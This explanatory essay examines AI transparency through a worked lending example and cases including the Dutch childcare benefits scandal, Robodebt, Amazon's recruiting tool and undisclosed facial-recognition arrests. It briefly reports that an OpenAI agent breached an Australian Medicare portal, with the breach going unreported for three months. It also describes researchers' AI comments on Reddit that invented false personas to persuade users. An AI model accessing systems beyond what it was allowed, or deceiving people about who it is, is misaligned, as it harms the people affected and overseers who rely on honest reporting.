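# Transparency of AI systems: the failures cited for it, and what disclosure can and cannot fix

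## What it means for an AI system to be transparent

The transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can find out that it is in use, how it works, and why it produced a particular result. Such systems are programs that score, rank, recommend, decide or generate content, and most recent ones derive their rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to assess loan applicants, employers to sift job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Legislators, judges and campaigners treat transparency as a main safeguard against harm from these systems, and often cite failures such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

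A label on a chatbot, a published table of error rates and a letter giving the reasons for a refusal all count as transparency, but a person who needs one of them may get little from the others. Writers on the subject also define their terms differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as separate properties. In its scheme, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) instead treats transparency and interpretability as parts of explainability, a scheme it credits to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Because the terms vary, it is safer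 to ask what information an organisation discloses, to whom, and when.

### Disclosure of use, system-level information and decision explanations

Disclosure of use means telling people that an AI system is involved in a decision, a conversation or a piece of content. It is mainly for the people affected, who otherwise may not know there is anything to ask about. It can come before the system is used, during a conversation, or in the letter that announces a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) gives the example of the airline Aer Lingus, whose bot handled customers' first questions on Twitter and identified itself only if a customer asked. People who do not know about a system can also blame the wrong cause for what it does. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* describes a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues in which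 62% of the Facebook users did not know that software selected the posts in their feed. When a post was missing, participants often thought a friend had chosen to exclude them.

System-level information describes how a system works in general, including its purpose, data, design, error rates or code. An organisation can publish it before the system has made any decisions. It is mainly of use to auditors, regulators, researchers and journalists, who can inform the public, but the people who work with a system need it too. The same textbook chapter recounts that when researchers asked radiologists what they would want to know about a tool for cancer prognosis, many of their questions were about how the tool compares with human experts, what data its makers trained it on, and whether it has information that the radiologist lacks.

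A decision explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular result about a particular person or input. The person affected needs it to judge whether the result is right, and so does an official who has to defend or overrule it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), make the same distinction between a system's general functionality and its specific decisions. They add that an organisation can explain both after a decision but only the functionality beforehand, because the reasons for the decision do not exist yet. They allow one exception, which is that if the model is a simple formula and the organisation discloses it in full, a person can in principle predict the reasons in advance.

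Someone with a general account of how a system weighs every factor can usually reconstruct a person's result from the facts about that person. But Walmsley notes that a particular account of one result is sometimes available without the general one, for instance when a person scored very high on a few key measures in a system that nobody fully understands.

Readers differ in how much detail they can use. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to decide whether they are addressing the people affected (including children and vulnerable groups), the staff who must pass an explanation on, or outside reviewers. The international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO, 2025) likewise sorts information by its relevance to different parties. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and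 Zaga (2025) borrow a distinction between nominal and effective transparency from David Heald's work on government. Transparency is nominal when an organisation releases information that its audience cannot understand or use. This can happen by accident or on purpose, for example when an organisation releases so much that nobody can find what they are looking for.

Some evidence suggests that current transparency practice suits the people who build AI better than the people who use it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. The three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders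 and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited most of the users and builders through a paid online panel and many of the policymakers through their own contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for these groups at large, though the gap between users and builders is wide.

### Why a system can be opaque

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring.

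The simplest form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company or state agency knows how its system works but does not disclose it, perhaps to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the rules. For example, the vendor of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will offend again, treats the calculation as a trade secret.

A system can be opaque because its audience lacks technical knowledge. An agency can publish all its code without helping a benefits claimant who cannot read it. But a programmer can read it for her, so expert help or a plain-language summary removes much of the difficulty.

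The complexity of learned models is harder to overcome, because even experts may not understand them. In older software, a person wrote each rule, so another person could in principle read the rules and work out the result. In machine learning, people supply the data, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its results fit the patterns in that data. The finished model can contain millions of interacting numbers, and an engineer who can see all of them may still be unable to explain why the model turned down a particular applicant.

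A single system can be opaque in all these ways at once. A court can remove the secrecy by ordering a company to hand over its model, but may then find that neither its own experts nor the company's can explain the disputed decision.

Developers respond to complexity in two broad ways. One is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. The other is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has given its result. A post hoc explanation raises the question of faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what produced the result.

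Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows how a post hoc explanation can match a model's predictions and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model made them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would be misinformed about how the first model made its prediction, and she might not notice, since an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. Testing is therefore needed to find out how often explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, and they warn that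 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

### What a refused applicant learns

An invented lender makes the differences concrete. It scores every applicant with the formula

score = 20 + 0.5 × (income in thousands) − 8 × (missed payments)

and approves anyone who reaches 50. One applicant has an income of 60 thousand, and her file shows two missed payments. Her score is 20 + 30 − 16 = 34, and the lender refuses her. What she learns depends on what the lender puts in its letter.

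| Kind of disclosure | Wording of the letter | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | "We used an AI system to assess your application." | Software took part. She learns nothing about the grounds. |
| General description | "The system considers income and missed payments. Income raises the score; missed payments lower it." | Which facts count, and in which direction, but not which of them cost her the loan. |
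| Formula alone | The formula and the pass mark of 50. | How the lender treats everybody. She can work out her own score if she knows what figures it holds on her. |
| Data and main reason | "Income: 60. Missed payments: 2. The main reason for refusal was the missed payments." | What the lender believed about her and what weighed against her, but not how far short she fell. |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With no missed payments you would have scored 50, and we would have approved the loan." | One change that would have reversed the result. |

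The formula is the fullest of these disclosures, and it is easy to use here because the model is inherently interpretable. An auditor can also use it to answer questions that a letter about a single case cannot. For example, the auditor can work out that one missed payment offsets 16 thousand of income (8 ÷ 0.5 = 16) and ask whether that is reasonable. Neither the applicant nor the auditor could do this calculation for a learned model made up of millions of numbers.

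A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as something an organisation could give to anyone who asked. It is attractive because the recipient does not have to understand the model and the organisation does not have to reveal it. A computer can search for the smallest change to the inputs that produces the desired result, even when the model is a large neural network.

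Which change is smallest depends on how the lender measures change. The applicant is 16 points short. She would reach the pass mark of 50 with no missed payments and an income of 60, with one missed payment and an income of 76, or with both missed payments and an income of 92. To identify the smallest change, the lender must decide what change in income counts as equal to one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a measure, and they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. They also observe that the advice in a counterfactual holds only while the model stays the same. If the lender raises its pass mark next year, a clean record and an income of 60 will no longer be enough.

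### When the missed payments belong to someone else

Now suppose that the applicant has never missed a payment, and the lender put both entries in her file by mistake. They belong to another customer with the same name. Her true score is 50, and she should get the loan. The fault is in the data. The lender's formula is as simple as before, its arithmetic is still correct, and an explanation can still describe the calculation accurately.

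Knowing that the lender used AI does not help a refused loan applicant find the reason for the refusal, and a general description of the system helps little. She may suspect her payment record, but since she does not know the score needed for approval, she could as easily conclude that her income was too low.

With the formula alone, she can work out that something is wrong, but not what. She puts in the facts as she knows them, gets 50, and sees that the refusal contradicts the lender's own rule. Even if the letter also gave her score of 34, she could not identify the error, because that score would fit two missed payments, or no missed payments and an income wrongly entered as 28, or one missed payment and an income of 44.

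A person who is shown the data behind a decision can spot an error at once, such as a record of two missed payments that she knows is false. This is why the ICO asks organisations to tell people what information went into a decision and where it came from. Telling people the main reason for a decision matters more as the file grows, because a person who does not know which records influenced the decision may have to check tens of thousands of items, as Wachter and colleagues note.

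The counterfactual about missed payments works equally well, because she can recognise that the fact it relies on is wrong. But the lender could just as truthfully have written that she would have qualified with an income of 92. She knows that her income is 60, so she finds nothing to dispute and concludes that she earns too little. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may involve data that is correct and that the person cannot change, and leave out other data that she could have had amended.

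Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in the data entered into COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent of one another, about 73% of completed questionnaires will contain at least one error. With only two inputs, as in the lender's formula, about 2% would. Publishing the formula would not by itself expose any of these errors. To find out how many other customers the lender had mixed up, an auditor would need other system-level information, namely how the lender matches records to people and how often the match fails.

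To get her loan, the applicant still needs contestation, which means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. Here, that is an employee with the authority to remove the two missed payments from her record and run the score again. Walmsley argues that contestation does not strictly depend on explanation, since a person can dispute a result without knowing how the system reached it. If the lender rechecked the identity behind every record whenever a customer complained, the applicant could get her refusal reversed without saying what was wrong. If the lender only reviewed complaints that named a specific mistake, she would first have to see the missed payments on her record.

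## Cases in which people were not told that AI was used

The refused loan applicant knew that a lender had assessed her, so she knew whom to complain to. A person who does not know that software was involved may not know whom to ask. Campaigners and lawyers cite several such cases when they argue that the use of AI should be disclosed. In some, the concealment itself was the wrong, because people believed they were dealing with other people. In others, it hid a separate fault, such as a biased model or a mistaken face match. Disclosing the use of AI would end the deception, but it would not correct a biased model.

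### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing, and the researchers wanted to know how often language models could earn one. The forum's rules prohibit AI-written comments, and the researchers did not tell users or moderators about the experiment.

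The unsigned summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

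Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and style-trained ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the team commented, because the researchers left out posts that later disappeared from the forum. None of the comments carried an AI label, so the experiment cannot show how much the concealment contributed to their success.

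The accounts also told false life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the moderators' description of the invented characters, who include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Software developer Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) points out that the planned prompts let the model make up a persona and past experiences. Users were thus wrong about who was writing and whether the events had happened. An AI label would have corrected both beliefs, since a reader who knows that software wrote a comment also knows that it has no such past.

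The experiment became known because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it after they had finished. More than a month of exchanges followed, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. On 26 April 2025 the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million users. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported about 1,700 comments from 34 accounts. Reddit had already shadow-banned 21 of those accounts, meaning it hid their posts from other users without telling the account holder.

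The researchers reported that no user raised a concern that AI was writing the comments, and they took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody suspected AI, because a suspicious reader can move on without saying anything. Reddit, which can see how accounts behave as well as what they write, told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

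Nobody disputes that the researchers deceived users and profiled some of them without asking, but how much further harm followed is contested. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said it had caused harm. Sara Gilbert, a research director at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The university first told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. The evidence of harm is mostly the reaction of users, who wrote about 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement, many of them about trust.

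Earlier notice would have prevented this harm, since the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Users could have ignored a labelled comment or given it less weight, and the moderators could have refused permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its advice was not binding. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish, and the lead investigator received a formal warning.

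### Amazon's recruiting tool

In the Amazon case, secrecy about the recruiting software hid a fault in it. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that in 2014 Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' CVs. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

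The models in Amazon's recruiting tool learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women equally for software developer jobs and other technical posts. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon could then have truthfully announced that its software ignored the word "women's", but readers would have learned little about whether the software was fair.

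The company disbanded the team by early 2017. The public learned of the tool in October 2018, and only because five people familiar with the work spoke to Reuters on condition of anonymity. The claim that the tool was biased comes from them. They also said that it often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results, so discrimination was not the only reason for abandoning it.

It is much less certain that the bias kept anyone from being hired. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. No rejected applicant comes forward in the Reuters account. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) opens its case for wider disclosure with this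 tool and says that it "systematically disadvantaged women". That is a fair description of how the tool scored CVs, but the evidence does not establish that it changed who was hired.

Telling applicants about the tool probably would not have exposed the bias either. Amazon's specialists found it by looking at results across many candidates, whereas a rejected woman would have seen only her own rejection. A notice would have let her ask questions or consult a lawyer. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and other critics told Reuters that suing over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult because candidates might never know it was used. But a claimant who knew about the tool would still have needed evidence of how it treated men and women.

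System-level information would have been more useful here. Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations disclose error rates and the distribution of decisions across groups. They argue that these figures don't reveal trade secrets or help applicants game a system, and that an organisation with a large disparity should have to explain it and perhaps disclose more. If Amazon had published these figures, a regulator could have seen the problem without access to the code. The figures would also have covered people who would never have seen a notice on an application form, since part of the Edinburgh team's task was to build software that could search the web for promising candidates, some of whom might never have applied to Amazon.

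### Facial recognition behind an arrest

The consequences are more serious when the concealed system helped identify a criminal suspect. Facial recognition software compares a picture, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the person in the picture is not in the database, even the best match is someone else who looks similar.

*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer for the Washington Post, draws on records of more than 1,000 investigations, obtained from police departments in 15 states. Officers often left facial recognition out of their reports. They wrote, for example, that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or they credited the identification to a witness or another officer. As a result, many defendants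 never learned of the search. The reporters counted at least seven innocent people arrested after a mistaken match.

Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Kashmir Hill and Ryan Mac reported the case in the New York Times in 2023. The detective who applied for the warrant wrote that a "credible source" had identified Reid, but did not mention that facial recognition had been used. Reid spent nearly a week in jail before the authorities accepted that they had the wrong man.

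Reid's detention is an established harm, caused by the mistaken match. The concealment made the mistake harder to catch, because a judge who reads about a credible source will probably picture a person who knows the suspect. If the detective had named the software, the judge could have asked what other evidence there was before signing the warrant. This could have prevented the arrest, while telling Reid after his arrest could only have helped him get out sooner.

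Defendants also need to know about the search because it can affect evidence that seems independent of it. Police may show a witness a photo line-up that includes the software's match. If the match is an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit, the witness may well choose him for that resemblance. A defence lawyer who does not know why her client was in the line-up will treat the witness's choice as separate confirmation. If she knows, she can ask for the original picture and the other faces the software returned. If the match was correct, this information might not change the verdict, but the defence would have had a chance to test the match.

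### Eightfold's scores for job applicants

The US company Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, but job applicants have never seen the results it produces. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court in January 2026 on behalf of themselves and others in the same position. They allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and scores them from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, on how well they match a job. They also allege that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before a person has read their applications.

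Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal but did not get an interview. The web address of the application page contained "eightfold.ai/careers", but she says she received neither a separate notice that another company would compile a report on her nor a copy of any report.

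Her claim rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to lenders, insurers or employers. Before an employer obtains such a report, it must tell the applicant so in a stand-alone document and get her permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to correct it. The Senate committee behind the law reasoned that a person who does not know a report caused her rejection cannot "tell [her] side of the story".

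The central dispute is whether this law applies to Eightfold. In April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems, and that the law does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves provide. Kistler and Bhaumik anticipated this argument by citing Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They also rely on 2024 guidance from a federal consumer agency, under which a company that scores workers with data from outside the employer could fall under the law. That guidance now carries less weight because the government rescinded it in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*).

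The case has since moved to a federal court in northern California, according to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a case note by the law firm Akin Gump. It was apparently still undecided on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed it among the suits testing who is liable for hiring software.

No court has yet found that Eightfold did anything wrong, and the company disputes the claims. The plaintiffs say they did not receive the disclosures the law requires. If they are right about the law, the missing notice is itself the violation. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that they do not allege that the model is biased. The missing notice may or may not have hidden another problem. Kistler does not know her score or what data Eightfold held on her, and her lawyers describe that data "upon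 information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. Her file could have contained a serious error, or Eightfold could have scored her highly and PayPal could have preferred someone else.

Much general information about the system was already public. The complaint draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer that explains the scoring in three steps, from comparing the text of a CV with the job description to combining factors such as overlapping skills and seniority into a single prediction. But to find that post, an applicant had to know that Eightfold was involved and think to look, so the information was of little use to applicants who had not been told the system was being used.

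With the notice she wanted, Kistler could have checked the data for errors before PayPal made its decision. She could also have refused the report, though she alleges that opting out would have weakened her application. For someone who needs the job, being able to correct an error probably matters more than being able to refuse the report. Some places now separately require employers that use hiring software to give notice, whatever the court decides about this older law.

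### The Medicare portal breach

Organisations can also conceal AI incidents. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by operating websites and other software. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

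The breach and the delay are established, and according to the prime minister, the direct damage was small. Prompt notice could not have prevented the breach, but it would have let the government close the gap, examine the portal's records while they were fresh, and warn patients if the agent had reached anything about them. The government instead had no report to act on for three months, and it was fortunate that the effects turned out to be minor.

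A label saying that they were dealing with AI, which the Reddit users lacked, would not have helped here, because the agent was not talking to anyone or deciding anything about a person. The government needed whoever knew what had gone wrong to report it soon after finding out. A duty to report incidents therefore differs from a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and an organisation could comply with either while breaking the other.

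### How the cases came to light

Each of these cases became known through luck or someone's effort. Amazon's tool became public because insiders talked to a reporter, and the Reddit experiment because the researchers admitted to it. Reporters obtained police records, and Kistler and Bhaumik found lawyers willing to sue a software company. If nobody had done these things, the systems would have stayed secret and could not be cited as cases.

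Reported cases are not enough to calculate how often undisclosed AI harms people. The count is too low because it leaves out undiscovered uses. Journalists and lawyers also tend to choose the most striking examples, so the known cases may be worse than the typical one. Nobody knows how far these two distortions offset each other.

Kistler and Bhaumik cite press reports that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out applicants. Even if that share is right, it does not show how many applicants were unaware of the screening, or how many the software wrongly rejected. Dividing the seven known false arrests by the roughly 1,000 investigations in the Washington Post's records would not give an error rate for facial recognition either, because the arrests are known only where somebody discovered the mistake, and a defendant who never hears about the search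 is less likely to discover one. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a sample of cases chosen without regard to how they ended, and a way to check the result in each.

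## Cases in which decisions could not be explained or challenged

In the cases that campaigners cite most often for a right to an explanation, people knew the outcome but had no way to answer it. They had received letters saying that they owed money or would lose hours of care, or scores that put their jobs at risk. They either could not get reasons they could check or could not find anyone who would change the result.

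An explanation would not necessarily have protected the people harmed in these cases. Opacity caused the harm if a clear account of the decision would have stopped it. In some cases, opacity only delayed the discovery of an existing fault. In others it was incidental, because the people in charge already knew what was wrong or because the rule was harsh and anyone could read it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

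The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance and reclaims it if it decides they were not entitled to it. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many they would have removed anyway.

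Scholars often present the affair as a failure of AI. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) write that a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When parents tried to challenge it, officials told them they could not access its inputs, and some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". The members of parliament who investigated the affair attributed much less of it to the software.

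According to the House of Representatives' report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the press exposed a Bulgarian gang in 2013 that had claimed other Dutch benefits with fake addresses. The tax office responded by checking more applications before it paid, using a risk-classification model to pick out the suspect ones. Its developers had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents.

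The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this model's use of nationality was discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. In May 2018 the tax office's systems still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals, four years after it should have deleted that information (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The authority fined the office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*) and then €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. That list held 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022), and much of the information on it was wrong.

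The model, however, only selected which applications an official would examine. The office's subsequent decisions ruined families. If it found any error in a parent's paperwork, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, it set the whole allowance to zero. For example, an invented family has childcare costs of €11,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000. The parents must pay the other €1,000 but pay only €800. A proportionate rule might reclaim roughly the missing €200, but under the "all or nothing" rule the family owed €10,000. If the office also suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments, which would be about €417 a month for this family. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes.

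Many parents also came under suspicion through a process that needed no model. When a special anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, the office would stop its clients' allowances en masse, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists, so its report does not show how many of the ruined families the model had selected.

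An accurate explanation would not have helped the invented family. The office could have written that the parents had underpaid by €200 and therefore owed €10,000. The parents could have understood this and still lost in court, because the highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. The benefits law also had no hardship clause. The cabinet had rejected one when it drafted the law, in effect because the office was supposed to work mechanically and exceptions would get in the way.

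Other parents had done nothing wrong and could have shown it if they had known what the office held against them. NL Times (2020) reported that victims lost their allowance without receiving any reasons. If a letter had identified the missing timesheet or disputed payment, they could have responded, at least where an official was willing to read the reply fairly. Opacity was therefore part of the cause of these parents' losses. They needed an ordinary account of what was in their file, which officials could have given without understanding the model.

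An explanation of why a parent must repay a benefit does not cover why officials checked her file. A letter about a missing timesheet could have been entirely true and still have left out that the applicant's nationality had helped select her file for review. The data protection authority found the discrimination by examining the system. Until then, secrecy hid the practice from the people it affected.

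Many people inside government knew about the harsh repayments, so secrecy alone does not explain why they lasted so long. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Victims wrote to the minister that winter. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in a report, but the responsible state secretary at first thought the case was isolated. However, the House of Representatives committee found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information, so an older kind of secrecy, between officials and the people meant to supervise them, slowed the correction.

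### Compensation, and the dispute over who was a victim

The Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate the parents. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), official answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then. In October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, and about 70,000 people had applied (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*).

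The compensation office has itself been hard to challenge. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%). It took an average of 91 days in 2025, and 45 in 2026, to redact and hand over a parent's file, which can run to more than a thousand pages. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the foundation that handles most claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague went further than the compensation scheme by holding the state liable for the damage to one victim's children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* notes that the judges called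 the case exceptional and said the ruling did not extend to all the children affected.

It is also uncertain how many of the recognised victims were in fact victims. The government treated it as bias if the tax office had stopped an allowance without first sending a letter, because the parent then had no chance to show that there was no fraud. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, from seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Officials had warned from the start that many of these parents did receive letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records of those letters were accurate. The responsible politicians had blocked the use of the records, apparently for fear of seeming to mistreat the parents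 again. The finance ministry did not deny the figure but said that no sound conclusion was possible without reassessing every file.

If NRC's sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the compensated parents were victims. That would still be an enormous injustice, but the usual figure of 44,000 would overstate how many people were harmed by an unexplained decision, and overstate even more how many were harmed by an algorithm.

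### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed more people than the Dutch tax office did, and its software was simple enough for anyone to understand. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Those records gave income for a year or some other long period, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the government divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

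Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming the benefit, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| Step | What happened | What averaging assumed |
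|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 |
| Correct benefit | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the government bills her for $5,850. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, her annual income would also have been $26,000, and the debt would have been real. It is therefore impossible to tell from the yearly total whether she owes money. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and many welfare recipients move in and out of work.

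A recipient who saw this table would spot the mistake at once. Many never saw anything like it, because the department's early letters asked them to confirm or correct an income figure without making clear that the department would otherwise average the total. Better letters would have prevented some false debts, but the department also expected recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were five or more years old. Anyone who had lost them could understand the error and still have to pay.

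*The New Daily* (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government now puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*), which presumably includes people who received a demand and did not pay it.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, although the public was heavily criticising the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016. Journalists, welfare lawyers and recipients had worked out how it calculated debts within months of its expansion, but they could not see the government's legal advice. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful.

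In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging a person's annual income did not fit the legislation. The inquiry found that the proposal sent to cabinet left out the need to change the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. Since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not rely on them, and the department went on sending bills. In 2018 a law firm advised the department in a draft that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for the final version.

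The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. She described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred several people for civil or criminal action (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

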